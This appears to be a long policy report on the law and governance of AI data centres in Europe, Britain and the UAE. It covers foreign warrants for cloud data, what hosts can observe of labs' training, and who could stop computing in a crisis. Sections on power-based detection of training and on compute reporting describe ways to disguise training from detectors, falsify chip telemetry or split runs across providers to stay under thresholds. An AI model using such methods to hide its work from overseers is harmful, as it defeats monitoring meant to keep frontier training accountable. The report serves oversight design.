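| UAE personal data law | In force since January 2022, with details missing for years | Nobody, in general | Whoever decides how the data is used | Companies handling personal data |

#### The European Union

NIS2 is a directive, so each member state has to write it into national law. Portugal's version took effect in April 2026 and matters for Nscale's site at Sines. After the first warning of an incident, a company has to send a fuller report within 72 hours and normally a final one within a month. National authorities can inspect companies and audit their security. The maximum fine for the most important companies is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

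Each cloud or data-centre company has one supervising member state for the whole EU, usually the one where it makes its security decisions. If Nscale ran its EU security from Dublin, Irish rather than Portuguese officials would supervise Sines. A company with no EU establishment must appoint a representative in a country where it offers services. The rules may change again, because the Commission has proposed amendments to NIS2 along with a new Cybersecurity Act, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026).

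The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. If a hospital uses a Microsoft AI service, the hospital is normally the controller and Microsoft the processor. Nscale may be a further processor if it can access the data, but its status is less clear if it only houses encrypted machines. Data protection authorities can demand information from controllers and processors and enter their premises.

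The GDPR does not cover engineering designs or model weights that contain no personal data. A separate EU law, the Data Act, requires cloud companies to guard non-personal data held in the EU against foreign government access that would conflict with European law.

#### Norway

Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the EU. It has adopted the GDPR, which its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, enforces. NIS2 does not apply automatically, because Norway must first write it into national law. Norway's Digital Security Act, which took effect in October 2025, is based on the EU's earlier network-security rules.

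Norway also has a register of data centres. Operators must tell Nkom, the communications authority, who they are and what services they provide. They must also keep their sites adequately secure and prepare for emergencies, and Nkom can inspect them. Norwegian officials should be able to learn reliably from the register who runs a building at Narvik, but not who Microsoft's customers are or what those customers are doing.

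#### Britain

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, as Clark and colleagues report, but binding duties need legislation. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would regulate data centres as essential services. The government justifies this partly on the grounds that 28% of British businesses, and 62% of large ones, rely on data-centre services.

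As introduced, the bill covers most data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing load. The threshold is 10 megawatts for those a company runs only for itself. Loughton's planned 50 megawatts would be far above both thresholds. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise operators day to day.

Operators would have to send a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would have to report some security breaches that had not yet interrupted the service, and warn customers likely to have been harmed. If Microsoft had rented an entire site, it would be the data centre's customer and would then have to decide what its own users needed to know.

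The House of Lords was due to consider the latest amendments on 7 December 2026. The duties would not start immediately on Royal Assent because they depend on secondary legislation and new codes of practice, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. Loughton and Stargate UK are both stalled, so the rules may well be in force before either provides any computing.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is about security and does little to reduce dependence on foreign companies. In June the House of Commons rejected, by 255 votes to 77, an amendment requiring the government to publish a digital sovereignty strategy (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The government has proposed that information be shared internationally under the bill only with the EEA, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Telecompaper,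 *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The United States belongs to that alliance, so the restriction would not stop Britain from telling the US government about an incident at an American tenant's site.

#### The UAE and data embassies

The UAE's federal personal data law resembles the GDPR, but its exceptions are much wider. It excludes government data and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. Companies in the financial free zones of Abu Dhabi and Dubai follow separate data laws, so which law applies depends partly on where in the country a company has registered. More than three years after the federal law took effect, the government had still not issued the regulations needed to apply parts of it.

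A "data embassy" could limit the host state's claim. This is a data centre, or part of one, where the host agrees not to exercise its normal powers over another state's data. Estonia arranged one in Luxembourg in 2017 for backups of essential government records, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. France and the UAE said in February 2025 that they planned "virtual data embassies", and G42 has promoted a similar idea to foreign governments.

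No published agreement gives Stargate UAE data embassy status. A data embassy normally protects a government's records, so the American and Emirati governments would have to extend the concept to cover OpenAI. Even then, it would keep out only Emirati officials, and American courts could still issue orders to OpenAI because it is an American company.

### How do the EU's sovereignty levels treat American clouds?

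No rule in force gives European customers a simple way to tell whether a cloud service is subject to foreign law. The European Commission's cloud sovereignty criteria already score services on this, and they place two levels, data sovereignty and technological autonomy, below full sovereignty. But these are purchasing criteria, so a provider that does not want the Commission's business can ignore them.

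The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would apply a similar idea to public bodies across the EU. The Commission says three non-EU companies control over 70% of Europe's cloud market, while European companies' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Public bodies would assess how sensitive each use was and buy a service at a matching level. The estimates of demand in this table are the Commission's working assumptions, as Mondaq reports them, and the third is what the others leave over:

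| Level | Main test | Share of public-sector use | Microsoft | Nscale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | About 70% | Should qualify | Should qualify for EU sites |
| 2 | Staff also in the EU; protection against foreign access and sanctions | About 20% | Possible if it separates its European operations | Possible |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, or a recognised foreign country | About 9% | Not alone, while the CLOUD Act applies | Only if the Commission recognises Britain |
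| 4 | EU control without exceptions, including over software | About 1% | No | No |

The last two columns are partly inference. A British company could reach level 3 only if the Commission decided that Britain met several conditions. One is an EU decision that Britain's data protection is adequate, which it already has. Another is that no British law could make a provider disrupt a service or enforce sanctions that European law did not support. Britain might not meet this condition, because British sanctions bind British companies abroad. The proposal is marked as relevant to the EEA, but Narvik would not count as an EU site unless the EEA countries adopted it.

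Microsoft rents Sines from Nscale, a European company, but Nscale's ownership would not raise the level of a Microsoft service running there. The proposal assesses the company offering the cloud service, which would be Microsoft.

A company could assess itself for level 1. Higher levels would require an independent audit every year at the company's expense. A national authority would then have 60 days to reach a draft decision, and other member states would have another 60 to object. The authority could demand information and inspect premises.

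A company would not need to meet any of these levels to operate in the EU, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. The levels matter for public-sector customers. Anthropic could therefore rent a whole Portuguese data centre for its commercial services without meeting level 1.

Several European groups support the proposal, but others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026). *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026) argues that the proposal will probably preserve the status quo, because level 2 leaves room for American hyperscalers and the test excludes hardware. The criticism about hardware is clearly right, since a provider such as Nscale could reach level 2 and still be unable to expand without Nvidia.

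The protection for customers' data may also have a gap. Euronews (2026) reports that level 2 would stop customer data from being used to train AI in non-EU countries. Irion reads the draft more narrowly, as covering data the service generates but not explicitly everything a customer puts into it. The difference is important for an AI service because a ministry's uploaded documents are probably more sensitive than the service's logs.

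The proposal was still going through Parliament and the Council in November 2026. It is unlikely to be adopted before 2027, and the rules would apply a year after entering into force, so probably not before 2028. The main obstacle for American providers is the CLOUD Act, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said made it "difficult for American companies to reach level 3", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

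### What does the CLOUD Act require?

In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant did not apply abroad, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act requires a communications or cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data within its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data.

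Each part of that rule matters:

- **Subject to US jurisdiction.** The act did not make every foreign cloud company answerable to American courts. A court still needs a sufficient link with the company.
- **Possession, custody, or control.** Control generally means a legal right, or sometimes the practical ability, to obtain the data. A parent company usually controls what its subsidiary stores. The reverse is less likely, so an order to Nscale's Texas subsidiary would not automatically cover its parent's Norwegian data.
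- **Must produce.** The government still needs the normal legal authority. To get the contents of a customer's files, prosecutors in practice need a warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Basic account details need only a subpoena.

The act does not itself require a company to decrypt data. It also does not cover foreign intelligence, which American agencies collect under separate and more secret powers.

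#### Grounds for challenge

A company can always argue that the warrant is defective, that it asks for too much, or that the data is outside the company's control. The CLOUD Act adds another challenge, which the company must file within 14 days. It applies only if the customer is neither a "US person" nor a US resident, and if disclosure risks breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object. The judge then weighs both countries' interests, the customer's links with the United States and whether investigators could get the data another way.

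Britain has had a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States since October 2022, and Australia since January 2024. Norway has none, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019. A company that would break Norwegian law by disclosing data can still ask an American judge to take this into account under the older doctrine of comity, or respect for other countries' laws, but the US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign ban on disclosure does not remove an American court's power to order it.

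#### The agreement with Britain

The UK–US agreement lets investigators in one country send orders directly to providers in the other, for crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. American investigators may not use it to target people in Britain, and British investigators may not use it to target Americans or people in the United States. The agreement removes legal barriers in the provider's own country that would otherwise prevent compliance, but it creates no new duty to comply.

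This makes an American order easier for a British provider such as Nscale to obey. But the agreement is not exclusive, so American prosecutors can still serve Microsoft with an ordinary warrant for data in Britain. Microsoft could then try the special challenge if disclosure would break British law.

#### Is the American claim unusual?

European governments make similar claims. Since August 2026, the EU's e-evidence rules have let authorities in most member states order a provider that offers services in the EU to produce data, normally within 10 days, wherever the data is stored. Norway's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that police could search data that the music company Tidal stored on foreign servers, because they searched it through the company in Norway.

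The principle is therefore common, but it affects Europeans more, because American companies hold most of Europe's cloud data and European companies hold little of America's. A European customer of an American cloud is much more likely to have its data sought under a foreign order than an American customer is.

### A warrant for Microsoft data at Narvik

Suppose the Narvik data centre is running and a Norwegian shipping company uses a Microsoft AI service there. American investigators suspect the company of evading sanctions. They obtain a warrant for the questions it asked the model, the answers it received and the documents it uploaded.

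The warrant would bind Microsoft. Under 2017 US Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should approach a business customer directly where practical, but here the customer is the suspect. Microsoft could copy the data over the network from the United States or tell a subsidiary to do it. No American official would have to enter Norway, and nobody would have to tell Nscale. A court could also temporarily forbid Microsoft from telling the shipping company.

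Nscale probably could not read the data. In a typical arrangement of this kind, the tenant manages the accounts and keeps the encryption keys, so Nscale's staff could remove a disk but not read it. Data is harder to protect while a chip is processing it. Microsoft's control of the data is therefore more useful to a prosecutor than Nscale's physical possession of it.

The shipping company's data may not be at Narvik. An AI cluster can process a question in seconds and send the conversation to another data centre for storage. The warrant would cover that copy too, as long as Microsoft could retrieve it, but not a conversation that Microsoft had never saved.

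#### What would Norwegian law say?

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, which applies in Norway, a foreign court order is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. The usual route would be to ask the Norwegian authorities for legal assistance. Norway and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which provides for such requests. A Norwegian court could then order disclosure under Norwegian law.

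Article 48 still lets Microsoft hand over personal data directly if it has another valid basis under the GDPR, such as one of the exceptions for important public interests. European regulators read these exceptions strictly, so Microsoft would be taking a risk. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion based on Microsoft's 2025 revenue, though regulators rarely impose fines near the maximum. The Irish regulator might handle the case, because Microsoft's main European establishment is in Ireland.

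Datatilsynet cannot stop a transfer that it does not know about, and copying the shipping company's files might take minutes. Norwegian law can punish Microsoft afterwards and give it an argument to use in the American court, but it cannot make the data inaccessible to Microsoft's staff in the United States.

Sanctions evidence may also include ship movements, prices and cargo lists that contain no personal data. Article 48 of the GDPR would not protect these records, but the EU's Data Act might. In Norway, that depends on whether the country has adopted the Act.

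### What if the tenant were a Norwegian ministry?

If a Norwegian ministry rented the same machines directly from Nscale, installed its own software and kept the keys, Microsoft would no longer have any data to produce. American prosecutors could hardly order the ministry to hand over its data, because foreign governments have broad immunity in American courts. They would have to serve Nscale or ask Norway for help.

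An American court might decide that Nscale's business in Texas and West Virginia was not a sufficient link to records in Narvik. If it decided otherwise, Nscale could produce the data only in encrypted form. British authorities could try to use their own powers over Nscale, a British company, but would face the same encryption. The ministry's keys protect its data from both countries, and would do so whatever the provider's nationality.

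If the ministry buys a Microsoft service instead, Microsoft is the tenant again, and an American warrant can bind it. The ministry would have a stronger comity argument than the shipping company, because the request would concern another government's files. Microsoft promised in 2020 to challenge every demand for a European public-sector customer's data where it had lawful grounds. But a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

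These are the likely results for five arrangements at the same Norwegian location:

| Customer and supplier | Whom could an American order bind? | Who has readable data? | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shipping company using Microsoft, in Microsoft's own building | Microsoft | Customer and Microsoft | GDPR, mostly after the event |
| Shipping company using Microsoft, on Nscale's machines | Microsoft | Customer and Microsoft | GDPR, mostly after the event |
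| Ministry using Microsoft, on Nscale's machines | Microsoft | Ministry and Microsoft | GDPR, and Norway's interests as a state |
| Ministry renting directly from Nscale | Nscale, if the court finds a sufficient link | Ministry | Nscale has no keys |
| Ministry renting from a Norwegian provider with no American business | Probably nobody | Ministry | Investigators need Norway's help |

### What does a European provider add?

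When the tenant is American, using a European provider adds almost no protection against American demands for data. The first two rows of the table are identical, although Nscale owns the machines in only one of them. Protection would increase if the tenant were not American or did not hold the encryption keys.

The strongest argument for a European provider is that it gives the host government a company on site with no American parent. If Norway ordered Nscale to preserve equipment or admit inspectors, the US government could not simply tell Nscale's owner to refuse. That would help somewhat in a dispute about the building. But Microsoft would also have to obey Norwegian law at its own site in Norway, and Nscale depends on American customers, chips and investors, so it would be reluctant to side with the Norwegian government against them.

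A European provider is more valuable as an alternative supplier. The ministry can rent directly from Nscale only because Nscale is willing to sell computing without an American cloud on top, and it can rent only capacity that Nscale has not already sold to its American customers. A government that wants the protection in the fourth row has to rent directly from the provider.

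## What can a provider or a government see of the work a lab runs there?

A provider that rents out whole machines knows who its customer is, how many chips the customer has and how much electricity they draw. It does not normally know which model is running, what data the model is learning from or what the lab plans to do with the model. Host governments usually know less than the provider. The main AI safety laws place duties on the company that develops a model and almost none on the company that hosts it.

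### What does a provider measure?

Cloud companies keep detailed records so that they can bill customers, fix faults and catch fraud. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed six providers and read published privacy policies, including Fluidstack's. They concluded that providers already collect most of what they would need to estimate the size of a job. This table follows their account, except for the row on faults:

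| Observation | Where it comes from | What it reveals | Can the tenant disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Contracts, payments, login addresses | Who signed, but not always who owns the company or uses the chips | Yes, with false details or a shell company |
| Chip count and hours | Billing | The most computing the tenant could have done | Hardly |
| Power draw | Electricity meters | Whether the chips are busy, and in what rhythm | Partly, by slowing the work |
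| Network traffic | Switches and outside connections | Which machines work together, and how much data leaves | Partly, by slowing the work |
| Hardware faults | Error logs and repair requests | Which chips failed, and sometimes how large a job stopped | Not for long, because the tenant wants repairs |

A provider can estimate an upper limit on the tenant's work by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time and the share of that speed a real job achieves, which Heim and colleagues put at 34% in one example. On that basis, 30,000 GB300s can do about 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day. They would reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for the strictest European rules on AI models, in five days, and 10²⁶, the threshold in California, in about six and a half weeks. But the provider can't tell from the total alone whether the tenant trained one large model, ran fifty small experiments or answered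 users' questions.

Faults can help a provider tell whether a cluster is training a model or answering questions. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. During training, a single failure can stop every machine, so the tenant wants a replacement quickly. A cluster that answers questions can usually send those questions to another machine, so its tenant can wait longer for a repair.

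Providers do not normally inspect customers' code and data, but on ordinary machines this depends partly on their contracts. These generally allow inspection only with permission, for essential maintenance or under a legal order. Even with full access, a provider would learn little about the work's purpose, since the files for training a chatbot look much the same whether the lab plans to sell it or keep it for its own researchers. If OpenAI rents Nscale's Norwegian capacity through Microsoft, Nscale's records may list only Microsoft as the customer.

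### How do managed services and encryption change this?

The more of the software a provider runs, the more it sees. No public document says exactly which arrangement Nscale or Fluidstack has with each lab, so these are typical cases:

| Arrangement | What the provider can normally see | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant runs the machines in the provider's building | Power, cooling and visitors | Nearly everything about the work |
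| Bare metal | Also chip count, faults and network totals | Individual jobs, the model and the data |
| Managed cluster | Also the size, start and length of each job | The contents of the model and data, mostly by contract |
| Inference service | Often the model, and potentially users' requests | What users do with the answers |

Stargate UAE should be close to the first row if OpenAI and Oracle operate it as planned. G42 would probably own the chips but see less of the work run on them than Nscale sees of a job on its managed service.

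Encryption can hide more of a lab's work from the provider. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a "trusted execution environment", a sealed area that protects the tenant's code and data from the machine's owner. The chip can also sign a statement about what is running inside. Heim and colleagues suggest that a lab could use such statements to prove to a regulator that it had run a particular safety test, or had not used a particular dataset, without showing anyone the model. The regulator would then have better evidence than the lab's word. In 2024 nobody had fully tested this in ordinary commercial use.

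### Can electricity use reveal a training run?

Training draws electric current in a regular pattern because the chips repeatedly process a batch of data, combine their results and update the model's weights together. Answering users' questions produces a less regular pattern because the questions arrive less regularly.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test on a single Nvidia H200. The researchers put a sensor on its power supply and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, question-answering and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They also tried four ways to disguise training. A detector prepared for evasion, but not for the particular method being tested, caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four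 cases. It caught less than 99% in the fourth, which matters because an operator needs only one disguise that works.

Chips also report their own power use and temperature. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses these standard readings, which add no overhead and need no extra sensor. But whoever controls the machine can falsify or replay them. An outside sensor is harder to fool, but someone has to install it.

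Scaling up from one chip is difficult. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the rhythm of training in the power draw of a whole site, but it uses data generated from a mathematical model because it had no real measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks the current against what an operator says it is running. It counts a five-second recording as training only if the recording contains a complete weight update. The largest version of Llama 3 took about six seconds per update, judging by its published batch size and speed, so inspectors at a frontier site would therefore need longer recordings.

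When secret training is rare, even a detector with a small error rate can flag more legitimate jobs than secret training runs. If a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, 10 of them undeclared training runs, a detector that is right 97% of the time would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 30 legitimate jobs. Repeated measurements would help, unless the detector misclassified the same unusual program every time. Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high if providers have to report suspected violations to a regulator.

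False alarms matter less at the sites that Nscale, Fluidstack and G42 are building, where one lab may rent the whole site. The detector would be most useful to an inspector checking whether a lab had kept a promise to use a site in Abu Dhabi only for answering questions.

### Who has duties under AI safety law?

The three most relevant laws define their targets partly by the computing used to train a model:

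| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Direct duties on the data centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Those offering general-purpose models in the EU; stricter duties normally apply above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; above the threshold, also risk testing, incident reports and security | None |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties need over $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework; reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days | None |
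| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers, on similar thresholds | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | None |

The EU AI Act calls the developer of a model its "provider", so Nscale is a provider under the Act only if it releases a model of its own. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

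European law affects cloud providers indirectly. The developer of a model above the threshold must protect the "physical infrastructure" as well as the model, and in a rented building it can do that only by writing security terms into the lease. It must also document the computing and energy used in training, and may need the cloud provider's meter readings to do so. If the Commission had a right to see the cloud provider's figures, it could compare them with the developer's.

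California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but it counts a theft of weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a model were stolen from a Norwegian data centre, with no known deaths or injuries, the lab might not have to tell California, though the data centre's operator might still have to report the break-in to Norway's communications authority.

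California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough computing to train a covered model, ask whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's work. SB 53 does not include these requirements.

### What if a lab trains a model in Narvik and releases it elsewhere?

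Suppose an American lab uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model in Narvik, copies the weights to Virginia and offers the model only to American customers. California's law would cover the lab, because the law applies to developers of such models wherever the chips are. Norway would have a much weaker legal basis for oversight.

Norwegian officials could inspect the building and ask how Nscale secures it, and the data protection authority could ask the lab about personal data in the training set. The EU AI Act would not help much, because Norway has to write it into national law first, and even then the duties for general-purpose models depend on the lab offering the model in Europe. The Act also exempts research and development before a model's release. No Norwegian authority appears to have a general right to demand the lab's safety tests, or even to learn that the training run took place.

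Britain has no law specifically for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests some of them before release, but only with the developer's agreement. Ministers could use the Data Centre Covenant to request notice of very large training runs, but the covenant is voluntary. The data protection regulator could ask about personal data, much as in Norway.

No public Emirati law requires a lab to report a training run or hand over safety results, but officials may not need one, because G42 reportedly watches its regulated sites for signs of very large training jobs and its chairman is the national security adviser. In practice, the Emirati government could therefore get information that the Norwegian government has no clear right to request, and there are no published limits on how Emirati officials use it.

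In all three countries, the chips and the lab's staff may be within reach of the host's officials while training is under way. But after the lab copies the weights abroad and deletes the originals, there may be nothing left in the building to examine.

### Why does the theft of weights matter more than the loss of chips?

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may never find out, whereas the owner of a stolen rack of chips will notice and can buy another. Nobody can recall the copied weights. The thief gets the results of months of training for almost nothing and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Running the model still takes chips, and it loses value once freely available models match it, but neither limit helps much in the first few months.

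Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider and a careful customer can together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. A host state can also send people into the data center.

The safest policy would be to keep a model's weights in the lab's home country and have foreign users connect remotely. Most would barely notice the delay. But training a model abroad puts a copy of it there. In practice, serving customers from local machines does too, and some governments want local serving for sensitive work.

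There is no public list of countries where OpenAI, Microsoft or Anthropic will or will not store weights. They have said more about how they protect them:

- Microsoft has not said whether it built the "vault within a vault" it considered for the UAE. Its president, Brad Smith, said in 2024 that promising ways to encrypt weights during use were at least a year away, Free Malaysia Today reports.
- OpenAI called in May 2024 for chips that would keep weights encrypted until they reached an authorised processor, so that a copy taken from storage would be useless.
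- Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had limited how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. Its October 2024 safety policy required it to document how models would meet its security standard in a partner's data centre.

A licence condition required Microsoft to keep staff from arms-embargoed countries, and anyone on a US trade blacklist, out of its Emirati facility, according to two people who spoke to Axios (*Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*, 2024). That makes it harder for a Chinese employee to copy a model, but does not protect against an attack over the network.

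### What became of American controls on weights?

Smith predicted in 2024 that Washington would eventually adopt a general system, rather than one just for Microsoft and G42. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 briefly looked like that system. According to Hogan Lovells, the rule required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States and 18 allies. The rule did not cover published weights, or unpublished weights less powerful than the best published model.

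The control also covered weights produced abroad on controlled American chips. A company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia hardware in Abu Dhabi could have needed American permission to send the weights to a third country, even if none of the work took place in the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud providers that if they helped a company from outside the allied group train such a model, the weights might be exported without a licence, and the provider could have "aided and abetted" the violation. Providers were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. This nearly made hosts responsible for what their tenants trained, but it did not apply to American labs.

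BIS never enforced any of this, and the weights control ended with the rest of the rule in November 2026. The United States now has no general licence requirement specifically for model weights.

The government can still act against one company, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Its letter required a licence for any export, reexport or foreign transfer of the Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Read literally, the letter would have covered both copying either model's weights to a server in Norway and letting a Norwegian use the model from home.

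The legal case for applying export rules is stronger when someone copies a model's weights than when they only query the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling a query an export is a considerable stretch, because the user gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or code. Giving a foreigner access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology. The Commerce Department might reply that a rival can ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, but according to the essay, export rules do not normally treat the possibility of extraction as a release.

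Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Microsoft's Brad Smith defended the government's decision to act on an urgent cybersecurity risk, but said export control was the only tool it had. He called the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, 2026). A lab planning to store weights in Europe or the Gulf for several years cannot know whether it will receive a similar letter.

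### Should cloud providers report large training runs?

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government make providers verify their largest customers, as banks do. The scheme was meant to warn officials of sudden advances in AI and to close gaps in export controls.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which are easy to count and withhold. Few companies rent out clusters that large and few customers can afford them, so a regulator could watch a small number of transactions and leave ordinary cloud users alone. Renting is also easier to supervise than selling, because a seller has far less control over a chip once it is sold. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, point out that a provider supplies computing from moment to moment,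 can measure each customer's use and can restrict it at any stage.

Heim and colleagues later described how the checks could work. A provider would first list the clusters it rents out that are large enough to train a frontier model. For each cluster, it would verify the customer, have the customer declare what it planned to run, and compare that declaration with chip use, power use and network traffic. The provider would investigate doubtful cases and could report the largest training runs to the government.

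The United States began to do this under President Biden, whose October 2023 executive order called for reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, and on foreign customers' training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The first threshold equals about 40,000 GB300s, so it would have missed a cluster of 15,000, which could complete a 10²⁶-operation run in about three months. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for cloud companies in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later, and there is no public sign that the department finished those rules.

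The ownership checks in the November 2026 export rule bring back part of this, but BIS does not ask for reports on what American customers train.

#### Privacy

Heim and colleagues think the privacy risk is manageable because the scheme would cover a few large companies, and laws such as the GDPR mainly protect individuals. The data would be chip-hours and power readings, not conversations. Biden's proposed rules would have gone further by making providers identify every foreign customer, which drew criticism over privacy and competitiveness.

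Commercial secrecy is a bigger difficulty, because a rival that knew the date and size of a training run could predict roughly when to expect a new model. In Abu Dhabi, the same circle of officials oversees G42 and state-linked investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A lab might reasonably agree to report to Washington or Brussels but refuse to report to Abu Dhabi.

#### Splitting the work

A developer can avoid a reporting limit by splitting up a training run. It could do 6 × 10²⁵ operations with one provider, then copy the half-trained model to a second and finish it there, so that neither provider sees a run above 10²⁶. It could also use several providers at once or several customer accounts that hide its identity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that a single actor may be coordinating apparently unrelated customers.

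One remedy is to report the rate of computing as well as the total. The reports would then reveal a tenant working fast enough to pass the threshold within a few months, even if it left early. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that authorities can detect a run split among providers if each provider can recognise training on its own machines. Someone would still have to combine the records, and no single authority collects them from Norway, Texas and Abu Dhabi. Splitting work among providers is also not suspicious in itself, since Anthropic has contracts with both Nscale and Fluidstack for ordinary commercial reasons.

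#### Reporting on the main customer

A bank that reports one client usually has thousands of others, but Nscale got about half of its revenue from a single customer in the first half of 2026. It would have a strong reason to interpret ambiguous evidence generously. The scheme would work badly if it relied on Nscale to flag Microsoft's behavior as suspicious.

Routine reports would be easier for a dependent provider to make. If every provider had to file the same chip-hours and power figures each month, a provider could file them without accusing anybody, and a tenant would gain nothing by moving to a competitor under the same rules. Fines for false figures would give the provider a reason to be accurate. The duty would also have to cover Microsoft when it resells Nscale's capacity, or the report would identify Microsoft but not its customers. For a similar reason, Heim and colleagues would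 include companies that train models in their own data centres.

Officials could check the filings against electricity bills, because a grid company has no stake in whether a lab keeps its lease. They could use a monthly total to catch a provider that reported 10,000 chips in use but drew power for 30,000, though not to tell training from other work. This check would be harder at Monarch, Anthropic's planned site in West Virginia, where Nscale is to generate all the electricity itself. An inspector there would need readings from Nscale's own meters or the gas supplier's records.

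## Who could cut off the computing in a crisis?

The quickest ways to stop a lab's work at one of these sites are to cut the electricity or order the American tenant to stop. Either could take effect within hours. The US government has nearly complete control over chips that have not yet shipped, but much less over chips already installed. There is no public evidence that anyone can switch off installed chips remotely.

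| Who | Possible action | Speed | Legal basis | Effect on installed chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government | Revoke a licence or stop a shipment | Same day | Export rules | None at first |
| US government | Ban parts, repairs and updates | Same day, but months to hurt | Export rules | Slow decline |
| US government | Order an American tenant to stop | Hours or days | Export rules or sanctions | Tenant's work stops, but the chips still function |
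| Host state | Cut the power or seize the site | Minutes to days | Safety, energy and emergency law | Everything stops |
| Tenant | Move or delete its models | Minutes for a model, months for the capacity | Contract | Chips stand idle |
| Enemy | Bomb or sabotage the site | Minutes | None | Possible destruction |

### Chips that have not shipped

The US Bureau of Industry and Security can revise, suspend or revoke any export licence "without notice", and can stop a shipment at any stage, under *§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses*.

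G42 currently imports chips under an exemption, so BIS would have to change the rule to stop the imports. It could do this quickly, because such rules are exempt from the usual public comment and delay, according to the Federal Register notice for the July 2026 rule. That rule took effect four days before its official publication. BIS could also wait, because the exemption for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau gives notice otherwise.

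Nscale's European sites hold no licence that the Commerce Department could revoke, so the department would need a new restriction to stop their deliveries, such as adding Norway to the list of countries that now includes Malaysia. Nscale had only about a tenth of its contracted chips running in mid-November. Many of the rest are for American sites, but a new restriction could still block most of those due in Norway and Portugal.

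### Chips already installed

An owner can normally keep and use a chip that arrived legally, even after its export licence is revoked. To affect installed machines, BIS would have to restrict the supplies and services they need. It could do this with a temporary denial order, which eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures* allows when it is needed to prevent an "imminent violation". These orders usually last up to 180 days, and BIS can renew them. They forbid other companies to supply the target with equipment under American export controls or to service what it already has.

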